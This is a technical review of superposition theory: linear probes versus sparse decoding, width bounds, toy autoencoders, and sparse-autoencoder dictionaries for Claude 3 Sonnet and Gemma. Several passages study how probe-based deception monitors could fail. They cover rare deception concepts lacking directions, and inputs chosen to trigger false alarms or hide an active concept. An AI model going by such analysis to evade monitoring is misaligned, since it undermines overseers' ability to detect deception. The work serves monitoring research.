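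Even with only five concepts in a plane, a decoder can sometimes identify concepts that a linear probe can't. Suppose the directions w₁ to w₅ are spaced evenly around a circle, and at most two concepts are active at once, each at strength 1. The 16 possible combinations give 16 different points, so a decoder with a lookup table can always identify the active concepts. But no linear probe can detect concept 1. It would have to score the activations below its cut-off when no concepts are active, which gives 0, and when concepts 2 and 5 are active, which gives 0.62w₁. It would also have to score the combinations 1 and 3, and 1 and 4, above the cut-off, and therefore their midpoint, 0.19w₁, as well. This is impossible because 0.19w₁ lies between 0 and 0.62w₁, so a linear probe that scores both of those below the cut-off must score it below too.

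*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) defines a concept as being in linear superposition if a linear decoder can recover its value almost completely, and in non-linear superposition if doing so requires a non-linear decoder.

### Linear against quadratic

A width of order k ln(n/k) is enough if the decoder can be any function of the activations. This is a classical result of compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing a signal from few measurements. Of all the lists of concept values that would produce the observed activations, the decoder returns the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. For suitable matrices A, including most random ones, this recovers z exactly on every input with at most k active concepts.

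Fixed linear probes need much more. Garg and colleagues proved that a width of order k² ln n is sufficient and that one of order k² ln(n/k)/ln k is necessary. In both settings the number of concepts can still grow exponentially with the width. The extra cost comes from the number active at once. With a million concepts, 50 of them active, and all constants omitted, the formulas give:

| Decoder | Formula | Width |
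| --- | --- | --- |
| Sparse optimisation, sufficient | k ln(n/k) | about 500 |
| Linear probes, necessary | k² ln(n/k)/ln k | about 6,300 |
| Linear probes, sufficient | k² ln n | about 35,000 |

Sparse optimisation needs fewer dimensions because it estimates all the concepts together, so it can account for what the other active concepts contribute. A linear probe's weights are fixed before the input arrives, so they have to keep the interference small for every possible set of k active concepts.

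### How the two proofs work

In the proof that k² ln n dimensions are sufficient, each concept gets a random direction, which also serves as its probe. By the packing bound from the background section, when d exceeds 4k² ln n/ε², some set of n directions has every overlap below ε/k, so k active concepts add an error of at most ε. With a permitted error of 1/2, the constant omitted from k² ln n is 16, and the example needs about 550,000 dimensions.

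The lower bound is harder to prove because a probe need not point in the same direction as its concept. In an extreme construction, Garg and colleagues add one long vector to every concept direction and a different long vector, nearly perpendicular to the first, to every probe. The concept directions are then almost parallel to each other, and each probe is almost perpendicular to the direction it reads, yet the readings remain accurate. Limits on the overlap between directions, such as the Welch bound, are therefore not enough to prove the lower bound. The construction works only with long vectors. If all directions and probes have length close to 1 and the permitted error is small, each probe has to point roughly along its concept.

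The proof instead uses the n-by-n table of all products bᵢ·wⱼ, which measure how strongly concept j affects the probe for concept i. The diagonal entries must be close to 1. The table's rank, the number of linearly independent rows, is at most d. Noga Alon's 2003 theorem implies that a table with r rows, ones on the diagonal and all other entries below μ has rank at least of order ln r/(μ² ln(1/μ)). A low-rank table must therefore have some large entries off the diagonal.

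A contradiction requires more than one large entry, because a single concept adds little error. Garg and colleagues therefore apply Alon's theorem to every group of n/(4k + 1) concepts, about 5,000 in the example. If the layer is narrower than the lower bound, each group contains a pair in which one concept shifts the other's probe by more than ε/k. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are enough of these pairs for at least one probe to have 2k interfering concepts. At least k of those shift the reading in the same direction, so an input on which only k such concepts are active pushes it off by more than ε.

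A bias and an activation function do not help. For concepts that are either present or absent, Garg and colleagues proved a lower bound of the same order even if each probe only has to put its score on the correct side of its own cut-off, provided k is below √n. An increasing activation function such as a sigmoid never changes the order of two scores, so it cannot separate inputs that the weighted sum alone does not. (This version is also the relevant one for the example. With a million concepts and 50 active, the theorem about reading exact values applies only to permitted errors above 0.79, which is too loose to be useful.)

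### Whether probes fail at width 4,096

Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, put a million concepts with 100 active into the same formulas. They got about 920 dimensions for sparse optimisation and 20,000 for linear probes, and noted that a typical width of 4,096 is well above the first figure but far below the second. However, the theorem doesn't imply that linear probes must fail in a model of that size.

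The constant in the lower bound is unknown, so neither 20,000 nor the 6,300 in the table is a real minimum. The theorem also requires every concept to have an accurate probe, while a monitor may need only a few. A network could reserve one of its 4,096 dimensions for deception, and a probe could then read that concept perfectly even if the other concepts interfered badly with each other.

The most important reason is that the bound covers the worst input. Suppose a layer of width 4,096 holds a million concepts in random directions, and consider the probe for one of them. The 50 other concepts that raise its reading most have overlaps of about 0.065 each. If all 50 were active at strength 1, they would add about 3.2 to the reading, more than three times the signal from the concept itself. About 15 of them would add as much as the concept does. But 50 concepts picked at random produce a typical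 error of √50/64, or about 0.11.

For such typical inputs, the required width grows only linearly with k. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, proved that if the concept directions are random and the activations contain no other noise, all n readings are within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ once

d ≥ (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ)

With a million concepts, a permitted error of 1/2 and a 1% chance of failure, 4,096 dimensions are enough for 26 active concepts, and 50 would need about 7,600. The formula is conservative. Vompa's simulations, with up to 4,096 concepts and 512 dimensions, agreed better with a normal approximation to the interference than with the formula, especially when failures were rare.

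Vompa fixes the set of active concepts and draws the directions at random, whereas in a trained model the directions are fixed and the inputs vary. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) covers this second case for readouts with a bias and a ReLU. If the directions are spread out evenly enough and the active set is random, the readout finds exactly the right concepts with high probability for k up to order d/ln n. In the worst case, with random directions, the paper guarantees success only up to order √(d/ln n). At width 4,096 with a million concepts, and with constants omitted, these limits are about 300 and 17 active concepts.

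The normal approximation also helps with the question of sudden failure. The following estimates are for a million random directions at width 4,096, with every active concept at strength 1 and the best common cut-off for each k:

| Active concepts | Inputs on which all million probes are right | Chance of missing a given active concept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | 98% | 0.03% |
| 60 | 87% | 0.1% |
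| 80 | about a quarter | 1% |
| 100 | below 1% | 4% |

So at width 4,096 a full set of linear probes would usually work with 50 concepts active, despite the figure of 35,000. Between 50 and 100 active concepts, reading every concept correctly goes from nearly certain to nearly impossible. The drop is steep because a million answers must all be right at once, and any single probe gets worse much more gradually. For a monitor that watches one concept, only the last column matters.

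Calculations of this kind predate the interest in language models. In *Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks*, Frady, Kleyko and Sommer (2017) modeled working memory as a sum of random vectors and derived how accurately symbols can be retrieved from it. They found a capacity of about half a bit per neuron, which would be roughly 2,000 bits at width 4,096. That is more than the roughly 780 bits needed to specify which 50 of a million concepts are active.

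Real activations are less favourable than these estimates assume. Concepts differ in strength, and one active at 0.2 among 50 others at strength 1 would barely stand out from an error of 0.11. Concepts that often occur together may also have similar directions. Vompa's example is "Christmas" and "December", whose overlap helps a decoder in most texts but could mislead it in a text about Christmas in July. The estimates also assume that no attacker has chosen the input. An attacker who could activate the 15 most interfering concepts could set off a false alarm, and one who could activate concepts with the opposite effect could hide a concept that is active. Experiments would have to show how freely a prompt can combine concepts in this way.

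### Computing new concepts

A layer holds concepts for later layers to read and also computes new ones, such as "the speaker is lying about medicine" from "the speaker is lying" and "the topic is medicine". Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that a network can compute far fewer concepts than it can store. Directions for exponentially many concepts fit into d dimensions, but for the tasks they study, a network with d neurons per layer can compute at most on the order of d²/ln d concepts. For d = 4,096 this limit is about 2 million, again with constants omitted.

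In the main task, the network has to report, for each of m given pairs of input concepts, whether both are active. The inputs and outputs are both in superposition. A second task is to output the input concepts in a different order. In both tasks the architecture is fixed, and only the parameters determine which pairs or which order the network uses.

The bound comes from counting. The same m pairs can appear in m! different orders, and any two orders require different outputs on some input. The network therefore needs at least m! different parameter settings, and it takes log₂(m!) bits, or roughly m log₂ m, to distinguish them. A fixed number of d-by-d weight matrices at fixed precision has only on the order of d² bits, so m ln m can be at most of order d².

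The limit still holds if the network may be wrong on some fixed fraction (less than half) of inputs. Adler and Shavit select tasks that differ from each other on more than twice that fraction, much as the words of an error-correcting code differ in many letters. No single parameter setting can then stay within the allowed error on two of the selected tasks, and there are still enough of these tasks to require on the order of m ln m bits.

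This has the same form as the formula for how many facts a matrix can store, p ln p = d²/2, because reordering concepts amounts to storing a table of facts that assigns an output to every input.

Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit, with on the order of √m ln m neurons for m outputs. In the simplest version, each output gets its own small random set of neurons:

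1. A first matrix approximately recovers the input concepts from their superposition and adds both inputs of each pair onto that pair's set of neurons.
2. Each neuron subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so that a positive value remains only if both inputs are active.
3. A second matrix averages over each set, which weakens the noise from overlapping sets, and puts the results back into superposition.
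4. Further biases and ReLUs remove the remaining noise, so another such network can use the output without errors building up.

Inputs that take part in many pairs cause too much overlap and need separate treatment. The construction is also efficient only when very few concepts are active. Its basic form allows two, and extending it to k active concepts multiplies the width by a factor of order k·2ᵏ ln n. At k = 50, 2ᵏ alone is about 10¹⁵, so the network would be too wide to build. The lower bound still holds, since it already applies with two active inputs, but it is unclear how closely a real layer could approach it.

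Shi and colleagues stress that the bound applies to an architecture that can perform every task in the family. A single task can need far fewer neurons. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, showed that one layer can compute the AND of all pairs among n concepts with a width of about √n, up to logarithmic factors, if the number of active concepts is fixed. Adler and Shavit's bound would require far more neurons for an arbitrary list of n²/2 pairs, but the two results are consistent because "all pairs" is one task and takes hardly any bits to specify. In the version without superposed inputs, each neuron takes input from a random subset of the concepts and fires if at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons whose subsets include both members of a pair gives the AND of that pair. Shi and colleagues put the logarithmic factors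 for this version at about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million concepts, so the result describes only how the width grows.

Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Ball and the Box*, give constants for a related problem. They ask how wide the stored vector must be if separate units, one per pair, read all the pairwise ANDs from it. For random directions and random inputs, they found exact thresholds in the limit of many concepts. With the best cut-off, the width needed for all outputs to be correct with high probability is

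k(3√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(n − k)))²

For a million concepts with 50 active, the ANDs need a width of about 9,300. The general method gives about 3,200 for reading the million concepts themselves. The 500 billion ANDs need only about three times that width because they all depend on the same million readings. With a cut-off halfway between the scores for one and two active inputs, the width needed for ANDs rises to about 13,000.

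The threshold also depends on what counts as success. If the average number of errors per input must vanish, the halfway cut-off needs about 14,200 dimensions instead of 13,000. One unusually high reading can cause errors in thousands of ANDs at once, so rare inputs can keep the average high even when almost every input is free of errors. A monitor that combines many readings would have the same weakness, with few false alarms on most days and occasionally many at once.

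### What a failed probe leaves open

A layer may represent deception even if a linear probe cannot find it there. In the example with five directions, a non-linear decoder reads every concept without error, although no linear probe can read any of them. Compressed sensing shows that this could happen on a much larger scale, because activations can determine all their active concepts at widths where no complete set of linear probes works on every input. A failed probe therefore shows only that this kind of readout, trained on these examples, did not find the concept.

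The model itself might still use such a concept. Several layers together could pick it out, although a single neuron in the next layer could not, because a neuron is also a weighted sum followed by an activation function. Vompa cites a proof that transformers can implement iterative methods for sparse decoding, and infers that language models could hold concepts more densely than linear methods can detect. Whether trained models do so is unknown.

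A successful probe is also inconclusive. Hänni and colleagues proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs of its inputs linearly readable. A probe for "lying about medicine" could therefore succeed even if training never led the model to compute that concept and no later layer uses it.

The obvious remedy is a non-linear decoder. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true directions. They trained on some combinations of concepts, such as 1 with 2 and 2 with 3, and tested on others, such as 1 with 3. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both got worse on the new combinations. Sparse optimisation with the true directions recovered the concepts almost perfectly at every size they tried.

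A monitor of a real model does not have the true directions. When Barin-Pacela and colleagues ran the same optimisation with directions learned by a sparse autoencoder, most of the advantage disappeared, because many of those directions were substantially wrong. The gains on real activations were smaller. With a dictionary learned by classical methods, sparse optimisation beat standard autoencoders on all eight datasets for Gemma-2-2B. On the much smaller Pythia-70M, it was the only unsupervised method to outperform probes on the raw activations. In practice, the width of the layer may therefore matter less than whether anyone can find the directions the model uses.

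## The toy model of superposition: which concepts get a direction

The estimates for linear probes assumed that every concept has a direction. In a real network, training determines which concepts get one. If a concept has no direction, activations carry information about it only if it correlates with a concept that does.

Elhage and colleagues studied how training makes this choice in an autoencoder, a network that has to reproduce its input after passing it through a narrow layer. The input x lists the values of n concepts. A matrix W with d rows and n columns turns it into activations h = Wx, so column wᵢ is the direction of concept i. The output is

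y = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each output yᵢ is therefore a probe along wᵢ plus a bias bᵢ, followed by a ReLU. Training minimises the average of Iᵢ(xᵢ − yᵢ)², summed over all concepts. The researchers choose how often each concept is active and its importance Iᵢ, which sets how much an error on concept i counts.

Without the ReLU, the interference from adding a concept beyond the first d always outweighs the benefit of representing it. So the network keeps the d most important concepts and drops the rest, however sparse they are.

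### Dropping, sharing or dedicating a dimension

The earlier case of two concepts in one dimension shows how the ReLU changes this. The first concept has importance 1 and the second has importance I. Each is active on a fraction p of inputs, with a random strength between 0 and 1.

If the network drops the second concept, its best guess is the concept's average value. The loss is then I times the concept's variance, or I(p/3 − p²/4). If the concepts share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions, errors occur only when both are active. Both readings are then too low by the smaller of the two values, whose average square is 1/6, so the loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is better than dropping the second concept when

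p < 2I/(1 + 2.5I)

Two equally important concepts should therefore share if each is active on less than 57% of inputs. If the second is only a tenth as important as the first, the limit is 16%. At p = 0.01, sharing is still better even if the second concept is only about 1/200 as important as the first. If the second concept is more important (I > 1), the first is the one at risk of being dropped.

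Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a grid of importances and sparsities and plotted the results as a phase diagram. It had the same three regions: the network ignored the second concept, gave it the whole dimension, or made the two share. The borders were sharp because the losses of two arrangements cross there and the best one changes abruptly. (Shi and colleagues report another outcome in a version without biases. When both concepts are common and important, they can end up pointing the same way.)

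Networks with 20 concepts in five dimensions behaved similarly. When the concepts were active all the time, the five most important each got a dimension. As the concepts became sparser, the less important ones began to share dimensions first, and the most important kept their own longest.

### Fractions of a dimension

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, treat this as the division of a limited budget. They define the capacity of concept i as

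Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where the sum includes j = i. (Elhage and colleagues had introduced the same quantity under the name "dimensionality".) It is 1 if wᵢ is perpendicular to all other directions, 1/2 for a concept in an opposite pair, and 0 by convention for a concept without a direction.

The capacities add up to at most d. The products wᵢ·wⱼ form an n-by-n table whose columns lie in a subspace of at most d dimensions, and Cᵢ is the squared cosine between column i and coordinate axis i. Because column i lies in the subspace, Cᵢ is at most the squared length of the projection of axis i's unit vector onto the subspace. Over all n axes, these squared lengths add up to the dimension of the subspace.

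If more capacity for a concept always lowers the loss, the best allocation uses the whole budget. The loss must then fall at the same rate as capacity is added to any concept with 0 < Cᵢ < 1, since otherwise moving capacity from one such concept to another would lower the loss. A concept gets a full dimension if its rate is still higher than the others' at Cᵢ = 1, and no capacity if its rate is lower even at Cᵢ = 0.

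Scherlis and colleagues solved this exactly for a network that computes a weighted sum of squares, with weights vᵢ that act as importances. The result depends on the kurtosis K of the concept values, which is the average fourth power divided by the square of the average square, for values with mean zero. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for a quantity that is usually zero and occasionally large. If K is above 3,

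Cᵢ = ((K − 1)vᵢ/λ − 2) / (K − 3)

with values below 0 set to 0 and values above 1 set to 1. The number λ works like a price, set so that the capacities add up to d. If K is 3 or less, sharing never pays, and the d most important concepts get one dimension each.

Sparsity raises the kurtosis. A concept that is active on a fraction p of inputs, with values spread evenly around zero, has kurtosis K = 9/(5p), so sharing starts below p = 0.6. At p = 0.01, K is 180. Concepts then share if their importance lies between about λ/90 and λ, and those below that range get no capacity.

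A concept with low capacity can still be easy to read. For uncorrelated concepts, Cᵢ equals the share of the concept's variance that the reading along wᵢ explains before the ReLU. Two rare concepts in opposite directions each have Cᵢ = 1/2, yet a ReLU decoder can read both almost perfectly. But sharing dimensions makes the autoencoder easier to attack. Elhage and colleagues found that its vulnerability to adversarial inputs more than tripled as superposition formed, and closely tracked the number of concepts per dimension.

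### Ten thousand concepts in one layer

In *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same autoencoder on 10,000 concepts, with an average of 50 active on each input. The concepts were independent, equally important and equally common, and each had a strength between 0 and 2 when active. Only the width d differed between networks.

In narrow networks, the concepts split into two groups, one with directions of substantial length and one with directions of almost no length. Since the concepts were statistically identical, chance must have decided which group each one ended up in. In wide networks, all 10,000 concepts had directions of nearly the same length.

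To follow the change, Guo and colleagues used the order parameter r/n, where

r = (Σ|wᵢ|²)² / Σ|wᵢ|⁴

If some concepts have directions of equal length and the others have none, r is the number of concepts with a direction. As the width d grew, r/n rose smoothly and reached 1 at a critical width d*, a continuous transition from partial to full representation. Superposition occurred on both sides of the transition, since r was always larger than d.

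Growing fluctuations can signal an approaching continuous transition, but they were weak here. The spread of r/n across ten random seeds increased only mildly below the critical width.

The total changes smoothly, but each concept's direction has either substantial length or almost no length. Two networks slightly below the critical width may have nearly the same r/n even though only one of them represents a particular concept.

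### Where the threshold comes from

The critical width follows from comparing the loss from dropping a concept with the loss from keeping it. Let k be the average number of concepts active on an input, so each concept is active on a fraction k/n of inputs.

1. Dropping a concept costs its variance. The average square of an active value is 4/3, so for rare concepts this is about (4/3)(k/n), whatever the width.
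2. Keeping a concept exposes its reading to interference. Each active concept adds noise with a variance of about (4/3)/d, so the total variance is (4/3)k/d.
3. The concept is inactive on most inputs, and a negative bias stops the noise from passing the ReLU there. The bias has to be about √(2 ln(n/k)) standard deviations of the noise.
4. The bias also lowers the reading when the concept is active. Longer directions can partly compensate, but a fixed adjustment can't be right for every strength. The remaining error costs about (2/3)(k/n)(k/d) ln(n/k).

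The two costs are equal at d = ½k ln(n/k), or about 132 for these numbers. At that width it is still better to drop some concepts, because each additional concept also adds noise to all the others. Taking this into account doubles the width:

d* ≈ k ln(n/k)

For 10,000 concepts with 50 active, this gives about 265. The trained networks had a direction for every concept by a width of 350. The formula's dependence on k agreed well with experiments, but its constant is less reliable. For example, it predicts that more variable strengths raise the critical width, whereas in the experiments they lowered it. (Compressed sensing requires a width of the same form to recover k active concepts.)

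The loss follows different laws on the two sides of the transition:

| | Well below d* | Well above d* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main source of error | dropped concepts | interference |
| Loss per concept | about 4k/(3n) | about (2k²/(3nd)) ln(n/k) |
| Effect of doubling the width | small | loss halves |
| Effect of doubling k from 50 to 100 | loss doubles | loss rises about 3.5-fold |

A concept that has its own direction can still be hard to read accurately. At widths of 265 to 350, the typical interference is between 0.4 and 0.5, compared with an average strength of 1 for an active concept. If the interference is roughly normally distributed, a probe along the concept's direction would detect the concept with an AUROC of a little under 0.9. For a dropped concept, the AUROC would be close to 0.5.

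The same gap appears if we apply the formula to a layer of width 4,096 with a million equally common concepts. Training would give every concept a direction as long as fewer than about 550 were active at once. But by the earlier estimates, a full set of linear probes would make at least one mistake on nearly every input with only 100 active. Training can still give every concept a direction despite such mistakes because the autoencoder minimises an average error.

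### Common concepts first, rare ones last

Because real concepts are not equally common, Guo and colleagues made the frequency of the i-th most common concept proportional to 1/iᵃ and varied the exponent a. As the width increased, the most common concepts got directions first and the rarest last. More uneven frequencies raised the critical width. They also lowered the loss, because common concepts occupied a larger share of the dimensions and had less interference.

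Guo and colleagues do not discuss safety, but a concept such as "the model is deceiving its user" may be very rare in training data. If so, it would be among the last to get a direction, and a monitor might not find it, even in a layer that represents thousands of common concepts well.

A rare concept's disadvantage is probably smaller than its frequency suggests. Representing it reduces the loss only a little, but most of the loss it adds is also proportional to its frequency. The bias needed to keep out noise does grow as a concept gets rarer, but this adds only a logarithmic term to the required width. Suppose one concept is active on one input in a million, and 10,000 others are each active on one input in 200. By a rough extension of the formula, the network needs a width of about 480 to represent the rare concept, compared with 265 for one of the others, although the rare concept is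 5,000 times rarer.

This estimate assumes that training finds the best weights. In practice, a rare concept also appears in few training examples. Guo and colleagues trained for 30,000 steps with 10,000 inputs per step, so such a concept would have been active only about 300 times in total.

Importance can offset rarity. The loss from dropping a concept is proportional to its frequency times its importance, so dropping a concept that is 1,000 times rarer adds the same loss if the concept is 1,000 times more important. For a language model, importance presumably depends on how much the concept helps to predict the next word. Knowing that a character is lying can help a great deal in predicting what the character says next, and further training that rewards successful deception could make the concept of lying even more important. Elhage and colleagues also point out that language models contain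 information about people who are probably mentioned less than once per million words of text, so rarity alone doesn't exclude a concept.

If a layer drops a concept, later layers can't read it from there either. The network could still use a related concept, which might mislead a monitor. In the toy model, when two concepts usually occur together and there is room for only one direction, the autoencoder represents their sum and drops their difference. A layer might similarly represent what lying and telling a story have in common without distinguishing the two. A probe for lying would then also respond to fiction, and training the probe on more data would not help.

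### Jumps between arrangements

The transition that Guo and colleagues found is smooth because it concerns the fraction of a large number of concepts. With only a few concepts, the geometry of individual directions matters, and changes can be sudden. In one of Elhage and colleagues' experiments, five concepts shared two dimensions, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. When one concept was made rarer, the directions of the other four moved towards its direction. At a certain frequency, the arrangement switched to two opposite pairs, leaving the rare concept without a direction. The change is first-order because the losses of the two arrangements cross at that frequency.

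Jumps also happen during training. Elhage and colleagues tracked the capacities of many equally common concepts in a network that ended up storing them all in opposite pairs. Some capacities jumped from one value to another rather than moving gradually towards 1/2, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments. Elhage and colleagues suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many such small jumps. Chen and colleagues (2023) study these changes in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*.

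These jumps are consistent with the smooth transition, because Guo and colleagues compared finished networks of different widths, whereas a jump happens while a single network of fixed width is training. Their result doesn't imply that a concept acquires its direction gradually during training or keeps the same direction afterwards. As with the transition in overloaded Hopfield networks, a rearrangement of the directions could make an existing probe fail even if the number of concepts in the layer hardly changed.

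How far these results apply to language models depends on several assumptions. Concepts in text are strongly correlated, but Guo and colleagues model only correlation that affects all concepts alike, and found that larger swings in the number of active concepts raised the critical width. An autoencoder also has to reproduce every concept, whereas a language model needs only those that help with its task. The pattern of capacities also depends on the network. Many capacities cluster at fractions such as 1/2 and 2/5 in the autoencoder, but they vary smoothly in Scherlis and colleagues' model.

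When concept frequencies are very uneven, with an exponent a above about 1, the groups of kept and dropped concepts merge and the critical width is no longer well defined. Word frequencies have an exponent close to 1, so language may lie near the edge of the theory's range.

### Loss and width in language models

The best evidence that something similar happens in language models comes from how their loss depends on width. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, first trained toy autoencoders and varied the amount of superposition through weight decay, a standard training setting that shrinks weights at every step. With strong weight decay, the network represented mainly the most common concepts. When the setting pushed every direction towards length 1, nearly all concepts got a direction. The data were the same in both cases, so whether a rare concept gets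 a direction can depend on a training setting unrelated to the concept.

When the network dropped many concepts, its loss depended on how common the dropped concepts were. If the i-th most common concept had a frequency proportional to 1/iᵃ, with a above 1, the loss fell roughly as 1/dᵃ⁻¹. When all concepts had directions, the loss fell as 1/d for a wide range of frequencies, because the squared overlaps between directions also fall as 1/d.

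Liu and colleagues then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token, a word or word fragment, as a concept and took its direction from the matrix that converts the final activations into predictions. The average squared overlap between these directions fell roughly as 1/d, where d is the model's width. They fitted the models' loss with a constant plus a term proportional to a power of 1/d, and the fitted power was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for the Chinchilla models imply 0.88 ± 0.06. Doubling the width therefore cuts the width-dependent part of the loss by a little under half.

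This agrees well with strong superposition, but other explanations are possible. Wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that errors in those layers' processing may contribute about as much to the loss as interference does. Shi and colleagues consider the connection empirical and its mechanism unproven. Guo and colleagues cite an experiment by Sarkar and Deka (2026) that tests the other side of the transition. Small models trained to imitate a language model stopped improving at a certain loss if they were narrower than a critical width, which also scaled as k ln(n/k).

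Liu and colleagues measured the directions of tokens. The output matrix has a row for every token, including very rare ones, but no row for a concept such as deception. So even if the explanation is right, their result doesn't show that the intermediate layers have a direction for every concept a monitor might need.

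## Claude 3 Sonnet and after: counting concepts in real language models

Researchers look for concept directions in the intermediate layers of a real model by training sparse autoencoders on its activations. Unlike the toy autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder spreads its input over many more units, called latents. Ideally, each latent corresponds to one concept.

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic had released in March of that year. Given activations x, latent i computes

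fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·x + cᵢ)

so it is a linear probe with a cut-off. The autoencoder then rebuilds the activations as a sum of directions vᵢ, one per latent:

x̂ = b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, cut-offs and directions to minimise the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ × (the sum of fᵢ|vᵢ| over all latents)

The first term measures the error, and the second penalises each latent in proportion to how strongly it is active, so that only a few are active at once. Without the factor |vᵢ|, training could lower the penalty just by making fᵢ small and vᵢ long. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They work out afterwards what a latent responds to, mainly by reading the texts that activate it most.

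### Three dictionaries for one model

Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of three sizes on activations from halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active at once, and each dictionary explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Many latents in the larger dictionaries were "dead", meaning that they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens:

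| Latents | Dead | In use | Latents for San Francisco |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1 million | 1 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million | 2 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 12 million | 11 |

The larger dictionaries also had latents for concepts that the smallest one lacked, such as earthquakes. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them, even in the largest dictionary.

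Whether a concept had its own latent depended mainly on how common it was. Templeton and colleagues checked 100 to 200 concepts in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. A concept had a 50% chance of having a latent when its frequency in the text was slightly below one divided by the number of latents in use. By this rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens needs a dictionary with about a billion latents in use.

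Training also drops the rarest concepts first in the toy model, but there the network itself loses them. In Claude 3 Sonnet they are missing only from the dictionary, since the model evidently represents the missing boroughs. The dictionary may still encode a concept that has no latent of its own. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City.

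Some latents responded to deception, power-seeking or, in one case, "biding time and hiding strength". Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading too much into this, because knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different things. They also stressed that they had not shown any latent to be useful for safety. Shi and colleagues add that the examples were selected successes, not measurements of how well the latents detect anything. (For concepts chosen in advance, supervised probes have usually been the better detectors.)

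The frequency rule suggests that a dictionary could have latents for deception in stories and articles but none for an AI model deceiving its own user, because text of that kind is probably much rarer. Researchers could train the dictionary on more of it, but it is unclear how much that would help. The dictionaries and the model had learned from similar text, so Templeton and colleagues could not tell whether a concept's frequency in the dictionary's training text or in the model's mattered.

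### Why latents are not concepts

Researchers choose the number of latents in a *sparse autoencoder*'s dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), for example, sets it to the number of activation dimensions times a chosen ratio. Even with dead latents excluded, the number of latents is not a count of concepts, because several latents can represent the same concept and a single latent can represent more than one.

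Splitting may reflect finer concepts that the model uses, as with San Francisco, but it also happens when there are no finer concepts to find. Shi and colleagues describe a demonstration by Makelov and colleagues (2025) with data from two round clouds of points in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower training loss than the best dictionary of two. In a language model, Braun and colleagues (2024) found a dictionary that used 593 latents for one direction, which had almost no effect on the output beyond the first position in the text. When they trained a dictionary to preserve the model's output instead, it used only two latents for that direction.

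Another problem is absorption, where a latent for a general concept doesn't activate when a latent for a more specific concept does. For example, the concepts "starts with S" and "is the word *short*" might have perpendicular directions of length 1. On the word "short", a dictionary with one latent for each concept activates both, for a penalty of 2λ. If the second latent's direction also includes the direction for "starts with S", the first latent can stay inactive, which lowers the penalty to about 1.4λ with an equally good reconstruction.

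Shi and colleagues recount that Chanin and colleagues (2025) found this case in Gemma-2-2B, where a latent that otherwise detected words beginning with S fairly well did not respond to "short". Across many dictionaries, the average rate of absorption reached about 35%, and was higher in larger and sparser dictionaries. Similarly, the top examples for a deception latent could all involve deception while the latent still missed a kind of lie that has its own latent.

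Dictionaries that are too small instead merge correlated concepts. A related problem, described in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026), is that the usual matching test ignores sign, so one latent can match two concepts that point in opposite directions even though it is active for only one of them. Bal also compared 83 concepts with a published dictionary for GPT-2 small. Only seven had a reasonably close match, and one of the seven matching latents was never active when its concept was present. A few latents were the nearest match for dozens of unrelated concepts.

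Peng and colleagues found that most directions in a small dictionary recur in larger ones, so the directions aren't arbitrary. Even so, that layer of Claude 3 Sonnet could contain more or fewer concepts than the 12 million latents in use.

A real count should stay the same when researchers allow for more units. Shi and colleagues report one method that nearly meets this standard. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a language model with 67 million parameters into simple components. They varied the number of available components eightfold, but the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. In the dictionaries they trained for comparison, the number of latents in use grew with dictionary size. However, the components are parts of the model's computation, so their number is not a count of the concepts in its activations.

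### The unexplained residual

If the variance that a dictionary fails to explain came only from rare concepts without a latent, larger dictionaries should keep reducing it towards zero. Engels and colleagues (2025), whose results Shi and colleagues summarise, tested this on published dictionaries for one layer of Gemma 2 9B. With D latents, the unexplained share of the variance was approximately

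0.186 + 2.708 × D^(−0.317)

This gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 25% for 131,072. Extrapolating to the 34 million latents of the largest Claude dictionary gives about 20%, and the fitted curve never falls below 18.6% at any dictionary size. Because that floor is a feature of the fit, a much larger dictionary or a different method might still get below it.

Engels and colleagues could partly predict the residual from the activations with a linear regression, so it is not just noise. The average R² was between 0.15 and 0.72, depending on the dictionary. They could predict the residual's size even better. Large dictionaries also tended to do badly on the same passages as small ones.

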